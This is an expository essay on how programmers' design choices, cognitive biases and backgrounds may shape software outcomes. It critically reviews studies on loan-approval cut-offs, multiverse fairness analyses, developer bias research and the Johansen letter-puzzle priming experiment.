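The programmer may not notice the decision. The default cut-off is usually 0.5, and whether the middle row gets loans then depends on a single character, because the code can approve scores `>= 0.5` or only those `> 0.5`. The example exaggerates, since real scores rarely cluster at exactly 0.5. But people with scores near 0.5 are about as likely to repay as not, so a programmer can move the cut-off past many of them with little effect on accuracy.

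The choice of cut-off can have legal consequences. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes a guideline for American employers under which each group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. If a similar rule applied to these loans, the cut-off of 0.6 would fail, because the lower acceptance rate (20%) is only 40% of the higher one (50%). The cut-off of 0.4 would pass, because the rates are 70% and 80%, a ratio of 87.5%.

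A better specification would set the threshold for lending. If a repaid loan earns the bank g and a default costs it l, the bank should lend when the chance of repayment is above l / (g + l). When a default costs three times what a repaid loan earns, that threshold is 0.75, and the bank has a business reason to refuse loans in the middle row. Refusing them might still be unfair, but the decision would no longer depend on the programmer's default threshold.

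A single cut-off treats everyone in the middle row alike. But if accuracy is the only test, the bank could approve any selection of those 80 people and still expect to be right 68% of the time. Approving only the 30 from group A would give approval rates of 80% for group A and 20% for group B. Approving only the 50 from group B would give 50% and 70%. Tossing a coin for each person would give about 65% and 45%, while approving 30 of the 50 from group B and none of the 30 from group A would give exactly 50% for both.

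In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) prove results about collections of nearly equally accurate models. Their experiments on three datasets agree with the coin-toss example, in that a model picked at random from a collection is much less fair than the fairest one in it. However, their collection includes every pattern of yes and no answers that is accurate enough, many of which ordinary training would never produce. Ordinary training would not produce the perfectly equal selection above either, since no normal model separates people with identical scores by their group, and a lender that did so deliberately might be breaking the law.

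Ordinary models leave less room for modelling choices to change predictions, but still a lot. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates for a dataset used to predict which defendants will reoffend. Equally good linear models gave conflicting predictions for 44% of the people in the test data, and equally good decision trees did so for 69%. This matters in American discrimination law, where a firm can defend a policy that disadvantages one group more than others by showing that the business needs it. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that this defence can fail if another procedure would serve the firm just as well with less disparity, and that there will often be many equally accurate models.

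### Running every combination

Changing one choice at a time misses effects that appear only when two choices change together. A multiverse analysis deals with this by running every reasonable combination of choices and reporting all the results. Ten choices with two options each give 1,024 combinations. Psychologists introduced the method in 2016, when their field was having trouble reproducing its findings, and *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) applied it to machine learning. *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* (2023) describes the method's main purpose as finding out how much a result depends on the analyst's decisions.

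Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, used it to study fairness. They took American census data on people under 65 with incomes below $30,000, and the task was to predict who had public health insurance. They varied nine design choices, each with two to five options:

- whether to use race and sex as features
- whether to drop small racial groups from the training data
- whether to rescale numbers
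- how to group ages
- how to group incomes
- how to encode categories
- which of four types of model to train
- how to split the data into training and test sets
- where to put the cut-off

This gave 61,440 combinations, and they trained and scored a model for each.

Their measure of unfairness, the equalized odds difference, compares racial groups on two rates: how often the model predicts yes for people for whom yes is correct, and how often it predicts yes for people for whom no is correct. The score is the larger of the two gaps between groups, from 0 for equal rates to 1 for the largest possible gap. In the loan example, the cut-off of 0.6 approves 68% of the people in group A who would repay but only 34% of those in group B, which gives a score of 0.34. With the cut-off of 0.4, the score is 0.06.

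Across the 61,440 models, fairness scores ranged from 0 to 1. Accuracy ranged from 42% to 72% and correlated only weakly with fairness (0.19). Simson and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in fairness each choice explained. How the programmer split the data explained 37.5%, the cut-off explained 8.1%, and the combination of the two explained a further 31.3%. For example, using a 10% quota as the cut-off produced the least fair models when the split kept the proportion of insured people equal in both sets, and the fairest models on average with any other split. No other choice, including whether the model could use race, explained more than 1%, and neither did any other combination.

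The full range of scores, from 0 to 1, probably exaggerates the programmer's influence. A model that gives everyone the same answer scores a perfect 0, and some of the 61,440 models were close to useless. At the other end, the score depends on the largest gap between any two racial groups, and the smallest group made up about 0.01% of the training data. If the test set includes only two insured people from a group, the share the model gets right can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. This may partly explain why splitting the data mattered so much, since the split determines which members of tiny groups end up in the test set. Simson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five random seeds and got very similar results, so the pattern isn't a fluke of one split, but it could still be a product of the measure. They don't claim that the same choices would matter most elsewhere.

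Simson and colleagues also tested how much the score depends on the evaluation. For each model they calculated the score in 28 ways, for instance by merging all minority groups into one, by leaving out small groups, or by testing only on people in Los Angeles. The models and their predictions stayed the same, but for 94.5% of the models, the most and least favourable scores differed by at least 0.9. One model scored 1, the worst possible result, under the standard evaluation and 0 under another. A programmer who wants a good score can choose an evaluation that gives one, which they call "fairness hacking". An honest programmer can do the same damage by choosing a convenient test early and never finding out that the model fails people whom the test leaves out. The evaluation affects which model the programmer releases, although it doesn't change what a finished model does to anybody.

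Researchers also choose which options to include in a multiverse analysis. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) describes a dispute over a political science analysis with 3.6 billion combinations of options. The sociologist Katrin Auspurg argued that it exaggerated uncertainty because most of the combinations were inferior. A milder version of this criticism could be made of Simson and colleagues, who included the option of dropping minority groups from the data because people do it, even though they tell readers not to.

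### Which options do programmers pick?

A multiverse counts every combination once, but programmers don't choose that way. Some options are defaults that nearly everybody keeps, and others are so eccentric that hardly anyone would try them. Let Bₖ be the bias of the program that results from combination k, and let qₚ(k) be the proportion of programmers of type p who would choose that combination. The bias transfer between two types of programmer, p and p′, is then

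Σ [qₚ(k) − qₚ′(k)] × Bₖ

with the sum running over all the combinations. The experiments on targets, architectures and thresholds measure Bₖ. They show that it varies a lot, sometimes among models of similar accuracy, and this puts a ceiling on how much bias transfer there could be.

In the loan example, the difference in approval rates is 30 points with the higher cut-off and 10 points with the lower one. Suppose 70% of programmers with a banking background choose the higher cut-off, because they have learned to fear defaults, compared with 40% of other programmers. The average difference will be 24 points for programs written by the first group and 18 points for those written by the second, so the bias transfer is 6 points. If both groups chose the higher cut-off equally often, the bias transfer would be zero.

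Those percentages are invented, and these experiments can't supply real ones, because the researchers fixed the options in advance and a computer worked through them. Independent teams get different results from the same data, which suggests that people do make different choices in practice. But the teams could differ for reasons unrelated to anyone's background or mental shortcuts, in which case qₚ would be the same for bankers and everyone else.

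## Which mental shortcuts do programmers take at work?

Software engineering researchers have studied programmers' cognitive biases since 1990, mainly to find out why projects run late and programs contain bugs. Their studies record choices that people made themselves, so they are relevant to how often different programmers pick each option.

Mohanani, Salman and colleagues (2017) mapped this literature in *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* and found 65 papers published up to 2016 that together cover 37 biases. Anchoring appears in 26 of the papers, confirmation bias in 23 and overconfidence in 16. They sorted the biases into eight families, using a scheme from information systems research. Some papers count towards several families, and a few biases fit none.

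| Family | What goes wrong | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | People favour what they already believe or want | Confirmation bias | 30 |
| Stability | People stick with a first or familiar option | Anchoring | 29 |
| Action-oriented | People decide too soon | Overconfidence | 22 |
| Pattern recognition | People pay more attention to familiar information | Availability | 19 |
| Perception | People process new information in a slanted way | Framing effect | 9 |
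| Memory | People recall events wrongly | Hindsight bias | 6 |
| Decision | People weigh costs and rewards badly | Preferring a quick fix to a lasting one | 3 |
| Social | Attitudes to other people distort judgement | Following the majority | 2 |

The families are rough groupings. Two members of the team sorted the biases independently and agreed on only 55% of them. *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* (Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli, 2026) restates the scheme but puts primacy effects (giving too much weight to whatever comes first) under stability instead of perception, where the original has them.

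The omissions matter more to anyone interested in unfair software. Stereotype bias, cultural bias and priming are not among the 37 biases, although the team searched for each by name. A later experiment tried to prime programmers with metaphors. The only social bias in the 65 papers is the tendency to follow the majority. The team also found no replications of any experiment.

### An hour with ten developers

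None of the 65 papers observed developers doing their normal jobs. For *A Tale from the Trenches* (2020), Chattopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues watched ten developers at work in an American software startup for up to an hour each and asked them to think aloud. The developers wrote code without AI assistants, unlike those in a 2026 study. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,084 actions, such as reading a file, editing it or running a program, and judged whether each involved a cognitive bias. They found 28 of the 37 biases on Mohanani and colleagues' list and grouped them into ten categories.

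Researchers who studied developers at work judged that 953 of 2,084 actions (46%) involved at least one bias. Developers later undid, redid or discarded 759 of these (80%), compared with 345 of the other 1,131 (31%). The most common category was fixation, which covers anchoring and similar ways of clinging to a first assumption. One developer reversed 91 actions, nearly 12 minutes of work, because he was convinced that an error came from the syntax of his query.

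The paper is less clear about how much time developers lost to biased actions they later reversed. It gives the share as 34.51% of their time, but the seconds it reports give 36.6%, and elsewhere it puts the loss at about 25%. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) reports that 70.07% of reversed actions in the study involved biases, but that figure is a share of the time spent on reversals. The share of actions is 68.75%. Third Bit's *Research*, a chapter for student programmers, states that roughly 70% of undone actions "could be attributed to cognitive bias", but the field study found only that biases and reversals went together.

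Even that association depends on how reliably the researchers recognised biases. Three of them independently labelled samples of the actions by type, such as "read" or "edit", and agreed well, scoring 0.80 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They settled the bias labels by discussion and reported no agreement score for them, so another team might have counted far fewer or far more biased actions in the same recordings.

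The researchers also had the whole of each session in front of them, including how each attempt turned out. A developer who tries the same idea five times and succeeds looks persistent, while one who fails looks fixated. If the outcome influenced the labels, biased actions would have a high reversal rate even if the habits behind them did no harm. In three of the ten categories, developers reversed every single action, 146 in all, which is suspiciously tidy for human behaviour. (Hindsight bias is one of the 37.)

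Reversing an action isn't always a waste of time either. One developer used her browser's tools to check how a change would look before making it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues give this as an example of reversing actions based on preconceptions, but it sounds like good practice. Their statistical test also treats the 2,084 actions as independent observations, though they came from only ten people and one man's mistaken idea accounts for 91 of them. A cognitive bias is a repeated tendency, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary mistake in an hour of observation.

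In follow-up interviews with 16 developers, 81% said that people often act on memory biases, such as using whatever solution they remember first, but the observers had found these biases in only 43 actions. Developers may overestimate how common the biases are, or the biases may be hard for observers to see.

### Starting from old code

In a 1974 demonstration of anchoring, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the 10 and 45% among those who saw the 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

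Software researchers use "anchoring" more loosely, to mean sticking to any first idea or existing piece of work. Mohanani and colleagues report that developers tend to reuse old database queries even when the queries don't suit the new task, and that errors in the old version carry over into the new one. This differs from anchoring on a random number from a wheel, because old code usually contains useful information.

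Enoiu, Cusmaru and Malm, in *Unveiling Cognitive Biases in Software Testing*, observed anchoring in a game. Twelve people with or working towards doctorates related to software engineering rolled dice, and an instructor answered each roll with a number. The players had to work out the rule, which was to count the dots surrounding a central dot on each die. Once somebody suggested that the dice stood for ASCII codes, the numbers computers use for letters and symbols, this idea dominated the group's thinking. The study illustrates anchoring well. Enoiu and colleagues call it a controlled experiment, but they looked for themes in transcripts and did not measure how strongly a first idea affected the players.

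Copying a query could harm a bank's customers. Suppose the bank has clean data on everyone who has applied for a loan. To fetch the records, a programmer takes a query that a colleague wrote for a credit card campaign and changes the dates and columns. The query still matches each person to a card account, so it silently leaves out people who don't have one, but it returns thousands of plausible records. The model then trains only on cardholders and predicts poorly which applicants without cards will be good borrowers. The omission is a design choice, because the data the programmer received included all the applicants.

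### What comes to mind

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In 1973, Tversky and Kahneman played people recorded lists of 39 names. Each list had 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. When asked whether their list had more men or more women, 80 out of 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

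Those people were not programmers, and the evidence about programmers is weaker. In a review, Mohanani and colleagues describe a study in which professionals searched software documentation using words that were easy to remember, and struggled when the answer was in an unfamiliar place. The review is inconsistent about whether this was harmful, describing the overall effect of prior knowledge on the searches as positive in one passage and negative in another that cites the same study. Chattopadhyay and colleagues give a clearer example of harm. One developer spent about five minutes looking for a function he half remembered, when he could have found a better one with a simple online search.

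A programmer's guess about how people live could affect users more seriously. Suppose the bank wants to stop people from submitting several applications under different names. The programmer considers using phone numbers to spot duplicates and wonders how many people share a phone. Friends and colleagues all have their own, so nobody comes to mind, and the programmer allows one application per number. An elderly man who uses his daughter's phone then can't apply if she already has. The program also blocks anyone else who shares a phone with an earlier applicant, however creditworthy they are.

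The programmer could have avoided this by counting repeated phone numbers in the bank's records. Availability is a way of guessing, so it should matter most where counting is impossible or where nobody thinks to check the guess.

### Tests that expect success

In software testing, confirmation bias means checking that a program does what it should and neglecting ways it might fail. In *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023) combined the results of an experiment on this bias, run in Oulu, Finland, with those of three replications.

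In the Oulu experiment, 43 master's students read the requirements for a music application and wrote down tests for it. The researchers called a test consistent if it checked something the requirements stated and inconsistent if it went beyond them. If the requirements state only that a phone number field accepts digits, for example, then typing a plus sign is an inconsistent test. The researchers listed 18 possible consistent tests and 50 inconsistent ones, and gave each student the score

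z = c/18 − i/50

where c and i are the numbers of consistent and inconsistent tests the student wrote. A student with nine consistent tests and five inconsistent ones would score 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. A score of zero means that the student covered the same proportion of each list.

The researchers excluded one student whose tests were all invalid. The other 42 produced 371 valid tests, and all 42 students scored above zero, even though their teachers had encouraged them to think of inconsistent tests. The score is somewhat harsh, since a student who wrote five tests of each type would still get 0.18, but the students also wrote far more consistent tests than inconsistent ones. It is debatable whether this was a bias, because somebody has to check that a program does what the client asked for, and it is reasonable to start with that.

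Half of the students had 30 minutes and half had an hour. In Oulu the time limit made no significant difference, but the four experiments together showed that time pressure increases confirmation bias. *What leads to a confirmatory or disconfirmatory behavior*, based on interviews with twelve software testers, also links time pressure to confirming tests, and experience to tests that challenge the program. This is some evidence that an irrelevant part of a programmer's context, such as time pressure, can change how they test. The experiments didn't measure whether time pressure also changed how a finished program treats its users.

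Professionals seem to have similar habits. Enoiu and colleagues surveyed 60 practitioners, and 58% said that less than a quarter of their tests used the system in ways its designers had not intended. There is no agreed standard for this share, so the result doesn't prove that they test badly. The survey also asked whether people reuse the same test values, such as always naming a user "test". The paper's chart shows that 21 of the 60 (35%) do, but its text says 59%.

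Testing can miss the fault in the rule that accepts only unaccented letters in a surname. The requirement is that the field should accept letters and reject digits. The tester enters "Smith", which the program accepts, and "Sm1th", which it rejects. Both results are correct, so the bank releases the program, and a customer called García can't open an account.

Confirmation bias explains only part of this. A tester who wanted to confirm that the field accepts letters could have entered "García" and found the fault. "Smith" came to mind first, perhaps because it is a common name where the tester lives. A preference for confirming tests leaves more faults in a program, but those faults could affect anybody. They mainly affect one group if the tester's idea of a normal user leaves that group out.

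### When a suggestion becomes a requirement

Fixation is the tendency to concentrate too much on one aspect of a problem. Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph (2019), in *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity*, suspected that the word "requirement" causes fixation in designers. They gave postgraduate students a list of 25 features for a health and fitness app and an hour to sketch a design. Some students received the features as ideas ("The system might measure calorie intake") and others as requirements ("The system shall measure calorie intake"). Two judges rated each design from 1 to 5 for originality and practicality.

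The first experiment had 42 participants in Britain, and the second had 34 in Finland. In the second, the requirements also came in order of priority. The average ratings were:

| Experiment | Wording | Originality | Practicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ideas | 3.43 | 2.52 |
| First | Requirements | 2.67 | 3.48 |
| Second | Ideas | 3.06 | 1.94 |
| Second | Requirements in order of priority | 2.06 | 3.12 |

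All four differences were statistically significant. The judges didn't know who had drawn which design, although Mohanani was one of the judges in the first experiment. The wording evidently changed what people designed, but it is less clear that fixation was the reason. The researchers asked participants how important the list had been to them, as a rough measure of fixation. Their answers helped to explain why the requirements groups' designs were more practical, but not why they were less original, and the theory was mainly about originality.

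It is also doubtful that this was a bias. The framing effect is a tendency to respond differently to descriptions that mean the same thing. "Might" and "shall" don't mean the same thing, since a client who writes "shall" is giving an order. Designers who kept more closely to the list when it used "shall" may have understood it correctly.

The habit can still hurt users if the order is bad. Suppose a client tells the bank's programmer that the form "shall collect two years of address history". The programmer makes both years compulsory, so someone who moved to the country last spring can't complete it. If the client had written "might", the programmer would perhaps have asked what to do about new arrivals. The wording is part of the specification, so this is not bias transfer. To test for bias transfer, researchers would have to give programmers with different backgrounds the same "shall"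 requirement and see who questions it.

### From the programmer to the user

Researchers have mapped several of these routes from human heuristics to biased AI. In *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases*, Vakali and Tantalaki (2024) connect four heuristics with seven kinds of AI bias through harmful actions at each stage of development. The heuristics are availability, anchoring, representativeness (judging things by how well they match a stereotype) and affect (judging by feeling). The AI biases range from unrepresentative samples to using a system for something it was not designed to do.

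The first harmful action they describe is choosing an unsuitable sample. They write that most face recognition systems learn from pictures of people in developed countries. They attribute this to representativeness, because developers assume these people resemble everyone else, and to availability, because developers prefer data that are easy to obtain. The resulting systems make more mistakes with darker-skinned faces.

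This is plausible, but Vakali and Tantalaki didn't run an experiment, and each step has other explanations. A developer may know that a collection of photographs is unrepresentative and use it because a better one would cost too much. The outcome for users would be the same, but a warning about stereotypes wouldn't change it. Their map is most useful as a list of hypotheses. An experimenter could test one by offering developers two collections at the same price and seeing whether they still choose the more familiar one.

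The experiments on programmers do not measure how the resulting software affects its users. *Cognition in Software Engineering* (2022), a survey of half a century of research, reports that studies of cognitive bias have relied on task performance and people's own ratings. The effects in Mohanani and colleagues' review include extra defects, poor searches and neglected maintenance, but not differences in how software treats men and women or people with different surnames. A defect could harm one group more than another, but researchers who only count defects would not detect the difference.

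Programmers need heuristics to get anything done, since nobody can consider every possible name or read all of the documentation before writing a line of code. Chattopadhyay and colleagues accept that biases sometimes save developers work, but they couldn't measure how often, because they had no record of how long the same task would have taken without the bias. Developers kept about a fifth of the actions that the researchers labelled as biased, and some of those may have been good shortcuts.

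But a shortcut that helps the programmer may fail some users. Suppose that the surname rule works for 98% of customers. The tester who tried only "Smith" has saved time and will probably never hear from the other 2%. The programmer has no reason to change the rule, so it would not appear as a reversal in a field study like Chattopadhyay and colleagues'. Their measure includes shortcuts that cause trouble for developers within the hour, but not those that cause trouble only for users.

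## Do background and context carry over into a program?

Researchers can test whether a programmer's background changes a program by giving people with different backgrounds the same incomplete specification and comparing what they do with it. Johansen and colleagues did this with a simple imaginary game, in one of very few experiments that test bias transfer directly. The experiment covers both parts of their hypothesis: that programmers carry over habits from their education or work, and that something they have just read can also sway them.

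### Where does H belong?

Participants had to imagine that they were programming a puzzle game for children. On the game board, a vertical line separates the letters A, E and F on the left from B, C, D and G on the right. The player drags the letter H to one side and gets a reward if the program accepts the placement. The instructions didn't state which side was correct, so each participant had to choose one and then explain the choice. Johansen and colleagues sorted the explanations into three types:

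- Balance: there are three letters on the left and four on the right, so H goes on the left to even them up.
- Shapes: the letters on the left have only straight lines and those on the right have curves, so H goes on the left.
- Algorithm: the letters follow a pattern, with one on the left, three on the right and two on the left, so the next four (G, H, I and J) go on the right.

Johansen and colleagues count any placement as correct. But a longer early version of the paper, *Studying the Transfer of Biases from Programmers to Programs* (Johansen, Pedersen and Johansen, 2020), explains that they adapted the puzzle from a book of brain-teasers. The book's version sorts the whole alphabet by shape. Someone who wanted to program the original puzzle should therefore reward the left side because of shape, the reason the fewest participants gave.

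The study had three cohorts. One consisted of psychology students, whom Johansen and colleagues call the social science cohort, and another of computer science students. The arts and culture cohort combined music and theatre students with people in arts and design who took the survey online for money. The percentages in the paper imply these numbers:

| Cohort | Usable explanations | Balance | Shapes | Algorithm |
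|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social science | 31 of 53 | 19 (61%) | 0 | 12 (39%) |
| Computer science | 43 of 51 | 11 (26%) | 3 (7%) | 29 (67%) |
| Arts and culture | 98 of 139 | 26 (27%) | 16 (16%) | 56 (57%) |

The main test compares the psychology students with the computer science students and leaves out the three who mentioned shapes. Among the remaining 71, 19 of the 31 psychology students (61%) gave balance as their reason, compared with 11 of the 40 computer science students (28%). A chi-square test, which measures how far the counts are from what one would expect if background made no difference, gives 8.17. A value that large would turn up by chance about four times in a thousand (p = 0.004). The size of the effect is

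φ = √(χ² / N) = √(8.17 / 71) ≈ 0.34

on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means that background completely determines the answer. By the usual conventions, that is a medium effect. It is also an imprecise estimate, since the 95% confidence interval for the gap of 34 percentage points runs from about 12 to 56.

A program contains only the rule about which side earns the reward, not its programmer's explanation. The choice of side is therefore closer to what a child playing the game would notice, although Johansen and colleagues treat it as a check on the explanations. Among students with usable explanations, 74% in psychology and 47% in computer science would have rewarded the left side. The same chi-square test on these figures gives 5.67 (p ≈ 0.02), so the difference is smaller but still there.

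The two measures can give different results. Eight of the computer science students saw a pattern that put H on the left. One arts participant chose the right side, then wrote that "actually left makes more sense" because it would balance the letters. That explanation counts as evidence for balance, but the game would have rewarded the opposite placement.

The experiment estimates the proportion of each type of programmer who would pick a given option, which is qₚ in the earlier formula for bias transfer. The modelling experiments couldn't provide this estimate. But the letter puzzle has no Bₖ worth measuring, because there is no reason to think that rewarding the left side would favour one group of children over another.

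### Were the cohorts comparable?

Johansen and colleagues argue that comparing cohorts let them isolate the effect of background. Researchers can't randomly assign people to a degree in psychology, so this would require the cohorts to be alike in other relevant ways. These cohorts didn't even take the same survey under the same conditions.

In the table, the psychology students differ from the other two cohorts. The computer science students and the arts participants gave balance as their reason almost equally often (26% and 27%). The psychology students were also the only ones who had to explain their choice without help. Many of their explanations were unusable, so Johansen and colleagues added a page listing possible explanations, including several patterns, for the other two cohorts.

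Vague answers were treated differently in the two cohorts. One psychology student wrote, "Because I think the pattern follows that path." Johansen and colleagues couldn't tell which pattern the student meant, so they discarded the answer. An arts participant who wrote something equally vague about a pattern then picked one from the list, and the answer counted as "algorithm". Johansen and colleagues could use the list to classify 22 explanations from the arts cohort that made no sense by themselves. Leaving out psychology students who had a pattern in mind but described it badly would make balance look more popular in that cohort than it was.

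Johansen and colleagues discarded 22 of the 53 explanations from psychology students and 8 of the 51 from computer science students. If eight of those 22 had been badly described patterns and the rest had remained unusable, the p-value for the difference between the cohorts would rise from 0.004 to 0.052, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. The difference in choice of side would also lose significance if half of the people with discarded explanations in each cohort had chosen the left, with figures of 64% for psychology and 47% for computer science (p ≈ 0.08). Nobody outside the team knows how the discarded answers would have changed the results, and some may have been about balance.

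The settings differed too. The psychology students took the survey wherever they liked, using an emailed link, while the computer science students took it in a lecture hall during a first-year logic course. Later in the survey, when Johansen and colleagues asked for words similar to "order and continuity", the computer science students' most common suggestion was "logic", which the researchers attributed to the course. If a logic lecture can affect which words come to mind, it might also make people look for patterns in a row of letters. That would be an effect of context rather than background, since a psychology student in the same lecture might have done the same.

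Another survey question raises doubts about Johansen and colleagues' preferred explanation, that people carry over the values or metaphors of their field. Participants ranked three "life-aspects": harmony and equality, aesthetics and arts, and order and continuity. Among both psychology and computer science students, harmony and equality was the most common first choice and order and continuity the least common. Yet most of the computer science students chose the algorithm. Johansen and colleagues note that order and continuity was often the computer science students' second choice and conclude that the ranking confirms their own assumptions, which is a generous reading. Computer science students may favour patterns because they practise finding them, whatever they value in life.

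The arts cohort fits the hypothesis least well. Its members mentioned shapes more often than the computer science students did, but the difference (16 of 98 against 3 of 43) could easily be due to chance. In the control group, which read a neutral text before the task, 70% of arts participants and 71% of computer science students chose the algorithm. Johansen and colleagues suggest that the arts participants were trying to think like programmers, and quote one who assumed that programming mostly involves mathematics. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because it can explain artists who choose shapes by their background and artists who choose the algorithm by their attempt to think like programmers.

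### An imaginary program

The participants in the experiment didn't write any code. They spent about a minute imagining how they would program the game and then answered questions about it. In a real project, a programmer who noticed the missing rule could ask the client where H belongs, and one who didn't notice might find out when a colleague tested the game. Johansen and colleagues reply that research on judgement normally starts with imaginary scenarios, to establish whether something is worth studying in real conditions. They accept that there are "obvious limits to how far we can stretch our conclusions", and mention the field experiment by Cowgill and colleagues as an example of a more realistic setting.

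They chose non-programmers deliberately, because people with no training in programming increasingly configure software, such as the controls for a smart home's lights and heating, and their habits could affect how it behaves. That is a good reason to study them, but they are not a substitute for professional programmers. Even the computer science students were taking a first-year course.

The puzzle was designed so that no answer was wrong. Because it doesn't favour either side, participants have to choose on some other basis, which Johansen and colleagues hoped would be their background or what they had just read. They call the result an innocent bias, unlike a racial or gender bias. But a preference between equally good answers is a habit or a taste, not a cognitive bias. Habit would also influence these answers more than it would most programming decisions, since a programmer deciding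 how to treat a missing credit history has at least some evidence to go on.

Some participants had good reasons for their choice. More than 30 of the 110 explanations from the arts cohort were about the puzzle as a game. One participant expected most players to put H on the right, next to G, and decided to reward the left because fewer people would think of it. This deliberate decision about difficulty is sensible if the client wants a hard game.

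### The philosopher's story

Before the task, every participant read a short story about a forgotten philosopher who had invented the riddle. Johansen and colleagues randomly assigned participants within each cohort to one of four versions. In one, the philosopher had led a life "filled with harmony and balance" and had taught others the importance of equality and fairness. Another was about beauty and the arts, and a third was about order, linearity and continuity. The control group read the fourth, in which the philosopher had stressed the importance of ethics.

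The stories were meant as primes, words that influence a later judgement without people noticing. To make sure people read them, Johansen and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten volunteers, disabled the back button, and asked whether the philosopher was a man or a woman, a question that sent readers back to the text for clues.

With all three cohorts combined, the explanations were as follows:

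| Story | Balance | Shapes | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 19 of 44 (43.2%) | 4 (9.1%) | 21 (47.7%) |
| Beauty | 8 of 38 (21.1%) | 6 (15.8%) | 24 (63.2%) |
| Order | 16 of 44 (36.4%) | 5 (11.4%) | 23 (52.3%) |
| Control | 13 of 46 (28.3%) | 4 (8.7%) | 29 (63.0%) |

The share of balance explanations rose from 28.3% in the control group to 43.2% among those who had read the balance story. To test this, one divides the difference by its standard error, which is roughly how much such a difference would vary from one sample to another if the story had no effect. Together, the two groups gave 32 balance explanations out of 90, so

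z = (19/44 − 13/46) / √[(32/90) × (58/90) × (1/44 + 1/46)] ≈ 0.149 / 0.101 ≈ 1.5

The usual standard for statistical significance is 1.96. A difference at least this large in either direction would appear about 14% of the time by chance.

This simple test is a little unfair to the hypothesis, because the two groups contained different mixtures of people. Psychology students, who liked balance anyway, supplied 12 of the 46 usable explanations in the control group but only 5 of the 44 after the balance story. Within each cohort, the share of balance explanations went up:

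| Cohort | Control | Balance story |
|---|---|---|
| Social science | 7 of 12 | 5 of 5 |
| Computer science | 3 of 14 | 5 of 13 |
| Arts and culture | 3 of 20 | 9 of 26 |

A test that compares people only with others in their own cohort and then combines the results (the Mantel–Haenszel test) gives z ≈ 2.3 and p ≈ 0.02. Johansen and colleagues don't report such a test. The result suggests that the balance story may have had some effect. But this was the most successful of three stories, and with three chances to find an effect, a strict researcher would require a p-value below about 0.017. Discarding answers may also have caused the shortage of psychology students in the balance group, and it can undo the benefits of random assignment.

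The result for the order story was the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. After reading it, fewer people chose the algorithm (52.3%, compared with 63.0% in the control group) and more chose balance. Johansen and colleagues attribute this to some of the story's words being too rare to work as primes, particularly the Norwegian word for "linearity". They discovered this only after the experiment, when they looked up how common the words were. Their explanation may be right, but "order" is not a difficult word, and they would presumably have counted a rise of the same size as a success. The share of people choosing shapes rose slightly after the beauty story, from 4 of 46 to 6 of 38, but these numbers are too small to mean much.

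Johansen and colleagues state in the body of the paper that the priming effects did not reach statistical significance. They omit this from the abstract, where they write that priming "can be used to moderate or exacerbate the effects" of a programmer's background. One result behind that claim is a rise in balance explanations among psychology students from 58% to 100%, but the 100% is five people, as the table above shows. Since 12 of the 17 psychology students in the two groups chose balance, all five in the balance group would have chosen it by chance about one time in eight. A summary of the work on the website of Pedersen's college goes further than the abstract. According to the summary, people tend to transfer their values and preferences to a program "during a coding process", although nobody in the experiment coded anything.

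### A prime or a hint?

Even if the balance story did change people's answers, it may not have worked as a prime. Participants read in the instructions that the game was based on the philosopher's riddle. If the inventor cared deeply about balance and equality, they could reasonably suspect that the solution involves making two sides equal, and a client who mentioned the inventor's values would likewise be giving a programmer a clue.

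Some participants applied the story they had read to the game. Johansen and colleagues quote a computer science student who reasoned that the player should get the reward for restoring the balance between the two sides, because the philosopher thought balance and equality were important. An arts participant began, "If this game is based on the philosopher's tenet of balance and harmony". Another, who had read the order story, argued that the right side was "in keeping with the continuity and linear structure of the game". During an early trial, a volunteer whose back button still worked returned to the story and changed some answers to match the philosopher's views.

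Johansen and colleagues describe the three quotations as conscious uses of the story and argue that most people who are primed don't realise it, so they wouldn't be expected to mention the story. This is true of priming, but people also wouldn't mention the story if it had no effect on them. Without the two who cited balance, their group's share of balance explanations would be 17 of 42, or 40%. Nobody knows how many others had the same thought without writing it down.

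The result may not count as bias transfer, which requires the specification to stay the same for every group. A description of what the riddle's inventor cared about is arguably part of the specification. If so, the experiment changed the specification between groups. A cleaner experiment would put the same words somewhere unrelated to the game, such as a news article that participants read beforehand, and test whether the effect remains.

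### Crime as a beast and crime as a virus

Johansen and colleagues had reason to expect the stories to work, because they modelled them on research into metaphors, in particular a well-known series of experiments about crime. In the first experiment in *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city, but both groups saw the same crime statistics. When asked what Addison should do, students who read about a beast were more likely to suggest catching and jailing criminals, while those who read about a virus were more likely to suggest tackling causes such as poverty and poor education. When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, students usually pointed to the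 statistics.

A second experiment with 347 people produced the same pattern, although the two reports differed by only one word. A later paper, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), found the effect even in people who could not remember which metaphor they had read. If a word people have forgotten can change how they want to fight crime, it seems plausible that a phrase in a requirements document could change how a programmer fills a gap in that document.

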